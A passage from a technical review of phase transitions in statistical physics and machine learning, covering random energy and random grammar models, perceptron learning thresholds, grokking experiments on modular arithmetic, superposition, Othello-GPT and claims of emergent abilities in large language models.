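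*Localization and free energy asymptotics in disordered statistical mechanics* (2019) gives the matching free-energy formula, in which the logarithm of the average weight, divided by n, equals β²/2 up to the critical value of β and is linear in β above it. In the linear range the energy stays constant because the system is already in its lowest states. The energy is continuous at the threshold, so freezing releases no latent heat. According to *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (2026), the free energy of a single random draw converges to the same limit as the average, so the transition is not an artifact of averaging.

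The frozen state also forms gradually. In the limit of large n, the chance that two independent observations of the system find the same state is zero above the critical temperature T_c and averages 1 − T/T_c below it. That average is one in ten at 0.9 T_c and one in two at 0.5 T_c. These values follow from the Poisson–Dirichlet law, which describes how the most probable states divide the probability. *REM universality and Poisson-Dirichlet Gibbs weights for linear random energy* (2026) reports the same law and freezing in a model with correlated energies, so neither requires the energies to be independent.

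Freezing resembles the description in Wissner-Gross's essay of diffuse activity gathering into a few concepts. But the control parameter in this model is temperature, the energies are fixed, and no learning is involved.

### Random grammars

The Random Language Model, which the physicist Eric De Giuli proposed in 2019, applies similar mathematics to text. It uses context-free grammars, which build sentences by repeatedly replacing hidden symbols. A hidden symbol such as "sentence" becomes two others, such as "noun phrase" and "verb phrase", and this continues until each hidden symbol becomes a visible word. With N hidden symbols, there are N³ possible rules for replacing one symbol with two.

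De Giuli gave each grammar rule a random weight, the exponential of a normal variable with variance 1/(2ε), where ε acts as a temperature. When ε is large, all rules have similar weights and the grammar produces babble, but as ε falls, a few rules come to dominate and the text gains structure. Simulations showed this change but did not settle whether it was a real phase transition. Nakaishi and Hukushima (2021), in *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model*, objected that the earlier analyses had not proved a transition. *Robustness of the Random Language Model* (2023) argued that the change becomes sharp in an idealised limit.

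Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026), in *Phase structure of the Random Language Model*, worked out such a limit. They let N grow without bound and lower ε at the same time, so that x = ε ln N stays fixed. The reason for this combination comes from the Random Energy Model, which freezes when the variance of the log-weights reaches twice the logarithm of the number of options. A hidden symbol has N² possible replacements, so its choice of rule freezes when

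1/(2ε) = 2 ln N², which gives x = 1/8.

Two weaker kinds of structure appear before that as x falls. A sum of many random weights stays close to its average, with small bell-shaped fluctuations, as long as no single term matters much. In this model, the fluctuations stop being bell-shaped at a value of x four times higher than the value at which the sum stops staying close to its average. The probability of a given pair of neighbouring symbols depends on a sum over N possible parents, whose fluctuations stop being bell-shaped at x = 1. The probability of a single symbol depends on a sum over N² terms, for which this happens at x = 1/2.

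| Rescaled temperature x | Structure of the text | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Symbols equally common, siblings uncorrelated | Order log N |
| 1/2 to 1 | Siblings correlated, symbols still equally common | Order log N |
| 1/8 to 1/2 | Some symbols more common than others | Order log N |
| Below 1/8 | A small set of preferred rules dominates | Order 1 |

The entropy rate is the average new information per symbol, and so also the shortest possible average code length per symbol. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026), a longer companion paper, finds that the entropy rate is about (1 − 1/(8x)) ln N nats for x between 1/8 and 1/2. For a grammar with N = 10,000 hidden symbols, this gives 6.9 nats at x = 1/2 and 4.6 nats at x = 1/4. At x = 1/8 this term is zero, leaving only a remainder that does not grow with N.

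The formula approaches zero continuously despite the fall from order log N to order 1, and the energy is also continuous. In units of ln N, the slope of the energy against x halves at the threshold, from 32 to 16. The transition is sharp in the limit, but it is a different kind of transition from the condensation of steam.

Finite grammars show only a smooth crossover, which sharpens unusually slowly as N grows because the theory depends on ln N. As N rises from 10 to 40, the number of possible rules grows from 1,000 to 64,000, but ln N rises only from 2.3 to 3.7. At N = 40 and x = 1/4, the leading term of the entropy rate is 1.8 nats, about the same size as the remainder that the limit ignores. Making ln N ten times larger than at N = 40 would require about 10¹⁶ hidden symbols. De Giuli reads Nakaishi and Hukushima's numerical results as allowing a true transition only for infinite N, so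 the two sides agree about finite grammars. For x below 1/8, the theory also relies on an approximate average over grammars, which simulations support but which has not yet been proved valid.

Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, found a transition numerically in a richer grammar, whose rules can refer to nearby context. Long-range interactions can cause transitions in physics, so they kept the context at a fixed length to exclude that explanation. They attribute the transition to the nature of language. Giorlandino and colleagues also found a transition, but without any reference to context, so context is not necessary for one.

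### Comparing random grammars with real text

Under Heaps' law, the number of different words in a text of length ℓ grows roughly as ℓ^b, with b near 1/2. A text a hundred times longer therefore has about ten times as many different words. Giorlandino and colleagues predict that the number of distinct rules grows with an exponent of 0.54 at x = 1/8, and suggest that natural languages lie near the transition.

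De Giuli's companion paper gives a different answer. Its formula for the exponent is √(8x), which reaches 1 at the transition, and a separate temperature with its own threshold governs the choice of words. After correcting for finite vocabularies, De Giuli estimates word exponents of 0.67 to 0.82 for six languages and 0.50 for Hebrew. A value of 1 would mark the threshold, so all seven languages would lie inside the frozen phase, not at its edge.

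De Giuli also used these estimates to predict how many words occur at each frequency. The predicted exponents fall within the error bars of published measurements for six of seven languages, with French just outside. The model reproduces some broad statistics of language with very few ingredients. Since other models also produce Heaps' law, agreement with it does not show that a frozen grammar is the cause.

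Both papers also compare the theory with OLMo 2. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek had measured the code length of text under several language models and found that it falls very slowly as the preceding context grows, over a wide range of context lengths. Giorlandino and colleagues matched most of the OLMo 2 curve with a two-parameter formula in which the code length falls as −½ ln ln K for a context of K tokens. De Giuli's companion paper fits the same curve with a three-parameter formula that approaches a constant as a power of K. The curve evidently doesn't distinguish well between theories, since one formula levels off and the other keeps falling.

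De Giuli extended the comparison to versions of Llama, Qwen and DCLM on the same collection of web text. All the fits put the text in the frozen phase, but the fitted exponent ranges from 0.21 for DCLM to 0.36 for OLMo 2. If the exponent depended only on the text, it would be the same for every model, so the fits must partly reflect differences between models. The fitted number of hidden symbols, N, is about 70 for this text, compared with roughly 10,000 from word statistics. De Giuli shows that changing one assumed coefficient raises N to 10,000 with equally good fits, and treats the fitted values of N as representative only.

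Even a perfect fit would not show that OLMo 2 went through a transition, because the measurements vary the length of the context given to the finished model while its size and training stay fixed. The condensation is in the grammar that generates the text, so if English has a value of x, that value does not depend on the size of the network trained on it. De Giuli leaves open how x and N might emerge from a learning process. A frozen grammar would make text more compressible, so a learner would gain more from finding its structure, but the grammar model does not predict whether the learner would find it suddenly.

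### A perceptron that recognises a rule at once

A perceptron, the simplest neural network, multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum. In a standard thought experiment, a "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" perceptron has to infer the teacher's weights from those labels. If every weight must be +1 or −1, the student can jump from poor to perfect performance.

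Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, describes a version with very noisy training, which Seung and colleagues had solved in 1992. Let R be the overlap between student and teacher, which is 1 if all their weights agree and 0 if half agree. The student mislabels a fraction arccos(R)/π of new inputs. With α training examples per weight and noise temperature T = 1/β, the free energy per weight, divided by T, is

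βα · arccos(R)/π − S(R).

The first term is the penalty for errors. S(R) is 1/N times the logarithm of the number of possible students with overlap R. It is largest at R = 0, because far more students match half of the teacher's weights than match nearly all of them. When noise is strong, β and α matter only through their product βα.

A perfect student always has a free energy of 0. For small βα, the free energy also has a minimum at a lower overlap, where many mediocre students outweigh the single perfect one. At βα = 1, a student at this minimum gets 39% of new inputs wrong. At βα = 1.69, the error is still 30%, but the free energy at the minimum has risen to 0. Beyond this value, the perfect student has the lower free energy, so the equilibrium error drops from 30% to zero.

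This is a first-order transition with supercooling. A student can stay in the mediocre state until βα reaches 2.08, where the minimum disappears. Its error is still 19% at that point, and then jumps to zero.

The jump depends on restricting each weight to two values. In a perceptron with 10,000 weights, a student with a single wrong weight mislabels about 64 of 10,000 random inputs. The student can't reduce that error gradually, because each weight is either right or wrong. If weights can take any value, the student can approach the teacher through ever smaller corrections. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) found the first-order jump in a three-class version when the teacher's weights were binary, but not when they were normally distributed.

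Without noise, the threshold lies at about 1.249 examples per weight. Physicists found it using an unproven method, and decades later Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) supplied a mathematical proof in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. They assume that the inputs are random, that the student knows the form of the teacher and the possible values of its weights, and that the numbers of weights and examples go to infinity at a fixed ratio.

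The teacher's N binary weights contain N bits of information. Up to the threshold of 1.249N labels, the best student needs an average of 0.80 bits to encode each label, or N bits in total. At the threshold, the labels determine every weight, so encoding further labels takes no additional bits. The total code length is continuous, but its slope drops abruptly to zero, as it did in the previous section when the rule for modular addition became shorter than a table.

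The threshold marks when the examples contain enough information, but an algorithm may need more examples to use it. Barbier and colleagues also analysed a fast method called generalised approximate message passing, which reaches perfect generalisation only at about 1.493 examples per weight. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) states that below the information threshold, exponentially many sets of weights fit all the examples. Some practical algorithms find unusual solutions among them that generalise better than the standard theory predicts for typical ones.

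Of the models considered here, the binary perceptron supports the compression argument most clearly. It is a learner whose generalisation error drops abruptly as the number of examples per weight, α, increases. But most of the abrupt gains between language models of different sizes came from families in which the larger models had less data per parameter. If we enlarge the teacher and student together without adding examples, α falls, and the ideal student can lose its perfect generalisation.

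More data per weight can also produce a sudden failure. Kinzel discusses a network of N neurons that stores random patterns and can recall one from a damaged copy. With a standard storage rule, recall works well up to about 0.14N patterns. Slightly above that, it fails abruptly, and the network settles into states unrelated to any stored pattern. Random patterns share no rule that the network could learn, so overfilling it destroys the memories without producing anything more general.

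### From word position to word meaning

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) derived a similar switch for attention in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*. Attention lets a language model combine information from different tokens by assigning them weights and mixing them accordingly. The weights can depend on the tokens' positions, their meanings, or both.

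In the main example, each sentence has two tokens, and each token is a list of d random numbers. A teacher mixes the two tokens with weights that depend partly on content and partly on position, and a student attention layer learns from n sentences. Cui and colleagues vary α = n/d, the number of training sentences per dimension, and track two order parameters: the student's overlap with the teacher's content weights and its overlap with the signal that marks position.

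The student's training loss has two important minima. In the positional solution, the student relies partly on position and has no overlap with the teacher's content weights. In the semantic solution, it relies on content and has no overlap with the position signal. The positional solution has the lower loss below a critical value of α, and the semantic solution does above it. Both order parameters jump at this critical value, while the lowest achievable loss stays continuous. The critical value generally rises as the teacher relies more on position, because the semantic part of the task becomes harder to detect.

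The switch also improves performance on new sentences, though not always enough to make attention the better choice. Cui and colleagues compared the attention layer with a simpler one that can use only position. The simpler layer was more accurate below the threshold. In every setting they tried, the attention layer overtook it either at the threshold or after a further increase in data.

To test the theory, they trained layers with d = 1,000 by gradient descent, and the results agreed well with it. However, they started training close to the solution they wanted to reach, which for the semantic solution required knowing the teacher's weights. From random starting weights, gradient descent sometimes reached the positional minimum, sometimes the semantic one, and sometimes became stuck elsewhere, so here too training does not always find the best solution.

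Cui and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, an attention layer's best solution can change abruptly from a simple mechanism to a more capable one. The model has one layer and one attention head, with simplified weights and random data in place of language. The derivation assumes, without full proof, that a certain algorithm converges. In experiments with correlated tokens or more flexible weights, the switch still occurred, but at larger amounts of data.

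### Neurons that align into groups

Zhi-Qin John Xu and colleagues use "condensation" differently, to mean the tendency of neurons in the same layer to form groups with similar outputs during training (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026, *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*). The rest of this section calls this neuron condensation. Small starting weights encourage it, as does dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

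The simplest example uses ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. If the input weights of two such neurons point in the same direction, one neuron can replace both. A layer whose hundreds of neurons share a few input directions therefore computes much the same function as a far narrower layer. The network is compressed in the sense that its weights are simpler and can be described briefly.

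Xu and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to fit a curve made from four ReLU functions, with starting weights of about 0.0001. The neurons quickly aligned along a few directions. The number of directions grew during training, and the network could fit more of the curve. They also found groups of aligned neurons in a small image classifier and in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a standard image network, but the effect was much less clear in ResNet-18's first layer.

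The theory predicts a sharp transition that depends on the size of the starting weights. In a two-layer network whose layers start at the same scale, the outcome depends on how fast the product of the two layers' starting scales shrinks as the number of hidden neurons, m, goes to infinity, after allowing for any fixed scaling of the output. If the product shrinks more slowly than 1/m, training changes the input weights by a vanishing fraction of their initial size. If it shrinks faster, the relative change grows without limit, and neuron condensation occurs. The transition is therefore a property of the learner, but the developer chooses the control parameter before training.

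Neuron condensation differs from freezing. When the Random Energy Model freezes, probability concentrates on a few states of a system in equilibrium. In Xu and colleagues' networks, gradient descent from small initial weights aligns many neurons in the same direction, and no temperature is involved.

The order of events also conflicts with Wissner-Gross's account. Neurons are most condensed early in training, when the network fits the data poorly. As the loss falls and the code for the training data becomes shorter, the neurons split into more groups and the network becomes more complex. Xu and colleagues connect neuron condensation with stronger reasoning in language models, but in their examples the starting weights or dropout bring the neurons together, and the pressure to fit the data divides them into more groups.

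## Experiments on small tasks: memorising, compressing and generalising

When researchers know a task's exact rule, they can train a network on the task and then inspect the network's internals to check whether it has found that rule. The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, which this report used earlier to compare a table of answers with a rule.

### Grokking and the circuit behind it

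Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on part of a small table of arithmetic answers and tested them on the rest. Test accuracy could go from chance to perfect long after a network had memorised its training examples, and smaller training sets needed more training. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, using 30% of the possible questions. All 30 memorised the training set within 250 steps, and 29 later reached 95% test accuracy, between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The timing depended on the seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights.

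Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network adds. It represents numbers as angles, like hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum, 420°, points in the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. For addition modulo 113, the network places the number a at 360ka/113 degrees for several whole numbers k. It uses trigonometric identities to compute the cosine and sine of the summed angle, then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the difference between the candidate's angle and the summed angle. The right answer scores 1 because the difference is zero. With k = 1 alone, its neighbours would score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for several values of k to separate the right answer from the others.

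Because Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could track its growth by measuring how well the network performed with only the circuit's frequencies and how well it performed without them. Training went through three phases: memorisation, circuit formation, and a cleanup in which the memorised material disappeared. Test accuracy jumped during the cleanup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the rule had then become competitive with memorised answers that had been acting as noise. Mehendale and Chopra repeated both measurements. On average, the loss with only the circuit's frequencies had completed half its fall about 2,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, and the loss without them had completed half its rise about 1,000 steps before that accuracy was reached.

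So the network was already developing the rule before its test score improved. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is a gradual strengthening of structure followed by the removal of memorised parts, rather than a sudden shift. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* describes a similar case, in which a network learns to tell whether a few chosen bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Its weights on the relevant bits grow gradually even though its error drops abruptly.

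### Weight decay and the amount of data

Weight decay can favour the rule over the table even when the training loss no longer does. At every step it multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1, which was 0.999 in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers. At that rate, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks to 2% of its size in 4,000 steps. If the rule can produce the same answers with smaller weights than the table, weight decay gradually removes the table and leaves the rule. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the cleanup phase this way.

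Too much weight decay destroys the rule as well. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network of 12,000 parameters learned addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs without decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also found a best strength, but it was 5,000 times higher for a transformer than for a plain feed-forward network, largely because the two used different training algorithms. So, unlike a temperature, a given strength of weight decay doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of pressure on the network.

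The amount of data is a better candidate for the control parameter. According to *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024), the delay in Power and colleagues' experiments is most marked near a critical training fraction, and networks generalise perfectly only above it. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a power law to the time to grok, with an exponent of −2.04 for the amount of data and −0.27 for the width of the network. Taken at face value, 41% more data halves the time, while a network would have to be 13 times wider to do the same. The exponent for width was fitted to only three widths. Still, the result agrees with the comparison of two-part codes, where with more examples the rule saved more bits than it took to state.

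Arithmetic may also exaggerate delayed generalisation. *Omnigrok* (2022) found it on images, film reviews and molecules too, but the effect was weaker and needed a slightly unusual set-up.

### Measuring how far a network can be compressed

If the compression argument is right, a network that finds the rule should become easier to describe. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, tested this by compressing networks at successive points in training. The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the weights. Nobody can compute this, but a compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that outputs the weights, so their combined size is an upper limit.

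Running a standard compressor, bzip2, on the raw weights showed almost nothing. The file size hardly changed during training, because most of it was noise left over from the random start and from training itself. DeMoss and colleagues therefore removed detail that the network could do without:

1. They replaced each weight matrix with a simpler one that acts along fewer directions, wherever that saved space.
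2. They rounded the remaining numbers to a grid.
3. They kept the simplified network only if its loss on the training data had changed by less than a set tolerance, and compressed it with bzip2.
4. A search program varied the number of directions and the spacing of the grid, and they recorded the smallest file it found.

The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than with naive compression. The usual tolerance for the change in loss was 1, which is generous. If the loss is in nats, a network that gave every correct training answer a probability of 100% could give those answers a typical probability of only 37% after simplification. The measure is therefore the size of a lossy summary of the network.

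The tasks were addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with 20% or 30% of the table used for training and six seeds each. In the regularised networks, compressed size rose during memorisation, then fell as test accuracy rose. Networks without regularisation also grew more complex as they memorised, but they stayed that way and never generalised. The rise and fall appeared at different tolerances. A cruder version of the measure, which used only rounding, did not show this pattern in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction.

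DeMoss and colleagues also designed a stronger form of regularisation. In their simplified account, a weight that can range up to λ with precision δ holds log₂(λ/δ) bits. Weight decay reduces λ, but halving a weight's range saves only one bit, and the network can still store information in the fine digits. They therefore added random noise to the weights during training, which makes those digits useless. They also penalised the number of directions each matrix uses. Networks trained with the noise, the penalty and weight decay generalised and compressed better than those trained with weight decay alone.

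This is the most direct evidence for the compression argument from any small task, because generalisation came with a simpler internal description. But the weights first grew more complex while the loss fell, as the representations of OLMo2 7B did.

DeMoss and colleagues also suggest that the change in complexity is the main mechanism behind grokking. Their curves cannot establish this, because a network might instead become compressible as a result of learning the rule and discarding the table. They call the change a phase transition, but they used one modulus and did not check whether the change sharpens in larger systems. They also plotted a standard bound, under which the test error is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the compressed size K, roughly √(K/2n) for n examples. With 2,554 examples, that term drops below 1 only if the network fits into about 5,100 bits,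 or 640 bytes. None of the networks compressed enough for the bound to rule out any error rate.

### Does compression cause the jump?

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* addresses cause directly. Mehendale and Chopra measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a weight matrix acts. If k directions matter equally and the rest don't matter, the effective rank is k. In transformers that grokked, the effective rank of the weights leading into the feed-forward block fell by about 60% after step 4,000. In seven transformers that memorised without generalising, it fell by 15% to 23%.

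The fall followed generalisation closely. It was steepest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, whether that happened early or late in the run. It began about 1,900 steps before that point, when test accuracy was typically already around a third. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports the same order on modular addition. In the networks that grokked fastest, effective rank was still about 50 when they grokked and reached about 7 only with much longer training.

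Timing alone can't settle the matter, so Mehendale and Chopra forced matrices to have low rank from the start by writing each as the product of two narrower ones. This split changes how training proceeds even when the rank is not limited, so they compared each rank-limited network with one that had the same split and full rank.

| Limit on rank | Feed-forward input: runs that grokked | Mean step | Embedding: runs that grokked | Mean step |
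|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (split only) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

The embedding is the matrix that turns each input number into a list of values. The finished solution needs about 13 directions in the feed-forward input and 8 in the embedding. Most of the rank caps left enough room for that, but they didn't reliably make grokking happen earlier, and often prevented it. The few averages that show earlier grokking include only the runs that succeeded. In a plain feed-forward network, the split by itself made grokking seven to eight times faster. Without the matched control, that speedup would have looked like an effect of low rank.

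Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a sign of grokking and not its cause. Their evidence is good for rank, but it doesn't entirely rule out DeMoss and colleagues' hypothesis, because rank is only one component of description length. A hard cap on rank from the first step may also prevent the network from finding a solution that gentler pressure would help it find, since the network may need spare directions during the search even if it doesn't use them afterwards.

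The same study supports another part of the compression argument, that a compact structure forms at the transition. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many directions each matrix needed to keep the transformer's outputs within 10% of their original values. About 3,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, the count was between 27 and 53. It was between 11 and 17 when accuracy reached 95%, and between 9 and 14 another 3,000 steps later. The drop was quick compared with the whole run, but the count passed through intermediate values.

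Counting the directions a network needs to preserve its test accuracy, rather than its outputs, can make it look compressed when it isn't. In a feed-forward network trained with squared error, that count fell from about 110 to 65 after grokking, while the number needed to preserve the outputs stayed at about 122. The gap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers had grown, so copies of the network that kept fewer directions still ranked the correct answers first.

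Evidence from other measurements is mixed. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) found that several measures of complexity dropped together at the transition, but it presents compression as a hypothesis about transformers and does not prove how training works. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) reports that the complexity of weights falls as networks learn and rises when they overfit. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), however, measured compressibility by how many weights could be removed with little loss of accuracy, and found no correlation between compressibility and test loss.

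### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without any pressure to simplify their weights, so such pressure is not necessary for grokking. The plain feed-forward network in Mehendale and Chopra's study grokked at about step 12,700 without weight decay and at about step 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1. Its effective rank fell only after generalisation, by 15% without decay and by 0.5% with it. The amount of compression therefore differed thirtyfold between the two settings, while the time of grokking hardly changed. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves for a simplified model that delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay, and gives explicit conditions.

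Transformers and deeper networks usually do need it, and Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced the reason to rounding errors. A network turns its scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. After memorising the training set, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which makes it more confident without changing any answer. Eventually the right answer's exponential is so large that adding the others to it has no effect in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. With a single competing answer, this happens when the right answer's score is about 16 higher. The computed loss is then exactly zero, the gradient for the correct answer vanishes, and learning stalls.

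Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows linearly for positive scores. Networks that had been stuck at chance then grokked with no regularisation, while their weights grew substantially. In a second experiment, they removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights. Training and test accuracy then rose without a long phase of memorisation first, and one version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

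These results suggest another explanation for why DeMoss and colleagues' control networks failed to generalise. Those networks were also transformers trained with cross-entropy and no regularisation, and they may have failed because the arithmetic broke down rather than because they lacked pressure to compress. Weight decay prevents both problems, so comparing networks trained with and without it can't show which one caused the failure. Prieto and colleagues did not measure compressibility, and their networks may well have become simpler in some sense as they generalised. Their results do show that neither an explicit penalty nor shrinking weights is necessary for generalisation.

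### Can a seed start the transition early?

Wissner-Gross predicts that structure from a large model will trigger the jump early in a small one. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025; not the group that studied neuron condensation) ran a related experiment in the opposite direction. They trained a small network until it had begun to generalise, copied its embedding into a larger network, and trained the larger network on the same data.

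Xu and colleagues almost eliminated the delay before generalisation in an eight-layer transformer learning modular addition by giving it the embedding from a small network that had reached only 30% test accuracy. Training both networks took about 74 seconds of computing, compared with 393 seconds for the transformer without the transferred embedding. On a simpler classification task, a network with three neurons can't exceed 75% accuracy, yet they proved that its first layer lets a larger network reach nearly perfect accuracy after a single training step, under stated assumptions about the noise and the starting weights.

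What the transferred embedding contained mattered more than the size of the model it came from. Xu and colleagues also tried several ready-made embeddings for modular addition. Sines and cosines like those Nanda and colleagues had found removed the delay completely. An embedding from one of OpenAI's commercial text models, a far larger network, did not remove it. Plain binary numbers helped with addition but not with multiplication. Xu and colleagues also took embeddings from the small network at eight points in its training. The large network generalised promptly only if the small one had already grokked, so the method still requires waiting for the small network to grok.

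Mehendale and Chopra's feed-forward networks show how specific such structure can be. Networks with different seeds learned essentially the same internal representation, but rotated differently. After a suitable rotation, the output layer of one network could decode another's hidden activity with 96% accuracy, compared with 1% without the rotation. Even with a rotation, the output layer could not decode the hidden activity of a network that had learned multiplication.

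The essay's prediction therefore holds in a limited form, since transferring useful structure from one network to another can remove the delay before the second generalises. The comparison with a dust grain fits less well. A dust grain makes supercooled vapour condense sooner but still abruptly, whereas in Xu and colleagues' experiments the abruptness largely disappeared and test accuracy improved steadily from the start. Prieto and colleagues removed the delay without transferring any structure, by correcting the direction of the updates, which suggests that the delay comes partly from the training method. None of these experiments tested the essay's proposal to move concepts from the middle layers of a large language model into a smaller one.

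### When features share a dimension

Superposition, in which concepts overlap inside a network, offers a clearer case of a jump. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features x through a narrow layer and reconstruct it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is the matrix of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They varied two properties of the data: how often each feature was active, and how heavily an error in it counted, which they called its importance.

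Two features and one dimension are enough to see the effect. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p, and when active takes a random value between 0 and 1. The first has importance 1 and the second a lower importance r. The network could use the whole dimension for the first feature and always output the average for the second, which gives an average loss of r(p/3 − p²/4). Or it could store the two in opposite directions, as x₁ − x₂, and read a positive number as the first feature and a negative one as the second. This is exact unless both are active at once, when each reconstruction is off by the smaller of the two values. Averaged over all inputs, the loss is (1 + r)p²/6.

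The two losses are equal at p = 4r/(2 + 5r), which is 0.44 for a second feature half as important as the first. If features are active more often than that, ignoring the second gives a lower loss. If they are active less often, sharing the dimension gives a lower loss, because the two features are rarely active together. At that value of p, the better of the two sets of weights changes abruptly from (1, 0) to (1, −1), while the lowest loss changes only in slope. Elhage and colleagues found the same three outcomes in trained networks: a feature was ignored, had a dimension to itself or shared one. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, and they described the change as first-order. In larger examples, features settled into regular arrangements such as opposite pairs and triangles, and individual features jumped from one arrangement to another during training as the loss dropped.

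In the toy model, new structure does appear suddenly in a network with limited room, but it appears when a property of the data crosses a threshold, while the width of the layer stays fixed. *How to Compress AI Timelines* gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, web requests and Korean text, and attributes this overlap to a lack of room. In the toy model, a lack of room is not enough to produce overlap, because when two features are frequently active, the network drops the less important one instead. Overlap also makes single neurons harder to interpret, so this transition leads away from separate, nameable concepts.

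### A board inside a network, or a bag of rules?

The Othello model that Krakauer and colleagues discuss is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022). After training on millions of randomly generated games, it proposed legal moves about 99.99% of the time. To find legal moves that reliably, a player has to know which discs each move has flipped.

Li and colleagues trained a second, small network to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. It was wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for a model with random weights. They then altered the activity so that it represented a different position, and the model's proposed moves changed to suit the new position. This shows that the model uses the information and doesn't merely contain it. Neel Nanda and others later found that a simpler, linear method also works if one labels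 the discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis, found that the model computes much of its board map with many separate local rules. One neuron might respond when a particular square has just been played and certain neighbours are occupied, and mark a few discs as flipped. The rules overlap, and together they are right nearly all the time. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish doing more with less, as a mathematician does with a few basic ideas, from doing more with more, by adding separate abilities one after another. The board map can still serve as the compact description of the game that compression ought to favour, even if the model needs many rules to compute it.

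A network can also learn a collection of local rules gradually rather than suddenly. Each local rule in Othello removes some errors by itself, unlike part of the rule for modular addition, so the network can add rules one at a time. Li and colleagues compared a trained model with a random one, so their results do not show how quickly the map formed during training.

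## Comparing models of different sizes: jumps in test scores

On small tasks, researchers can look for the rule inside a network. The claim that large language models suddenly gain abilities came from cruder evidence. Researchers collected scores on public tests from fully trained models of several sizes and plotted them against scale.

### The scores that started the debate

OpenAI's GPT-3 models, from 2020, popularised few-shot prompting, in which the prompt gives a few solved examples before a new question and the model's weights stay unchanged. Accuracy on three-digit addition appeared to jump with model size. The model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%, according to figures that Krakauer and colleagues take from a review of the field.

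BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, provided many more examples. On some of its tasks, scores stayed flat across most model sizes and then rose, which researchers called breakthrough behaviour. Besides arithmetic, these tasks included unscrambling words, transliterating from the phonetic alphabet and answering questions in Persian. Wei and colleagues combined such cases with results from other tests and listed the scale at which each ability appeared. The table gives a selection from their list.

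| Ability or method | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
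| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word meaning in context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing out reasoning steps for maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Writing out working for eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The last two rows concern methods, and the size given is the one at which the method began to help.

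In several rows, the model is the largest of its family, so only one model is above the threshold and it is unclear whether scores jumped or had just begun to climb gradually. The threshold sizes range from 40 million to 540 billion parameters, a factor of 13,500. These abilities therefore share no common threshold, whereas the properties of steam all change at the same temperature when it condenses. Factors other than size also mattered. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models stayed near it, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

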